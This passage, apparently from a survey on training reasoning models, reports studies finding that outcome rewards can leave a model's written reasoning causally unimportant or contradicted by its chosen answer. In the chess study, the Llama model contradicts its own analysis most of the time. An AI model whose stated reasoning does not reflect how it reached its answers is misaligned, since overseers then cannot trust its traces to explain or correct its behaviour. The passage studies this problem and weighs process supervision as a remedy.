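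Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured whether the reasoning affects the answer by cutting it off after each token. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

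where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to reason. The second measure is whether the reasoning is sufficient to determine an answer. A program removes the answer from the reasoning, and another language model then tries to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts agree.

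With a 3-billion-parameter model, outcome training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Neither measure tests validity, so a convincing but invalid argument could score well on both. But the results show that a higher success rate isn't evidence that the model's answers come from its written reasoning.

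Answer-probability rewards should help with this fault. If the model can already predict the answer at the start, $\ell_0$ is high and the reasoning can add little to the reward. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues added causal importance to the reward, the reasoning became more important and more sufficient, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested the reasoning more directly, using chess. They first taught two 8-billion-parameter models to write their analysis in a fixed format, with an estimated chance of winning for each candidate move. They then trained the models either on the quality of the chosen move alone or on both move quality and the accuracy of each claim, which a program checked against a chess engine. The last column shows how often a model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest.

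| Model | Training | Finds the best move | Follows its own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome reward | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome and checked claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome reward | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and checked claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

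After outcome training, the Llama model played far better moves but contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. On GSM8K, outcome training of a much smaller model raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the reasoning's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. According to the abstract, the arithmetic in the steps also got worse, but the results table shows a slight improvement, from 63.8% to 65.8%. Rewarding checked claims as well raised that figure to 90.5%, with 76.3% accuracy.

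This is good evidence that supervising intermediate claims can do something outcome rewards don't, but it isn't evidence for a learned PRM, since a program could check every claim exactly. The responses were also short and structured, unlike long traces with backtracking.

The same results support the counterargument that value is enough when only the answer matters. Kim and colleagues greatly improved the reasoning but gained at most 0.4 points in finding the best move. A developer who wants correct moves and can test them has little reason to spend resources on sound explanations. Value can also discourage bad methods indirectly, because a method that often fails will lead to wrong answers on other training problems.

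This reply works well for search, and for choosing among answers to problems like those in training. It fails for proofs, where the argument itself is what we want, and for anyone who wants to use a trace to find out why a system failed. It is also weaker for new problems, because a shortcut can succeed throughout training and fail later. For example, guessing from a pattern usually works in competitions, but it fails when counting the regions made by joining points on a circle with straight lines. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six give at most 31. A model that answered 32 would have used the same argument that earned full reward on the odd numbers. Without an answer key, only a check of that argument could reveal the mistake.
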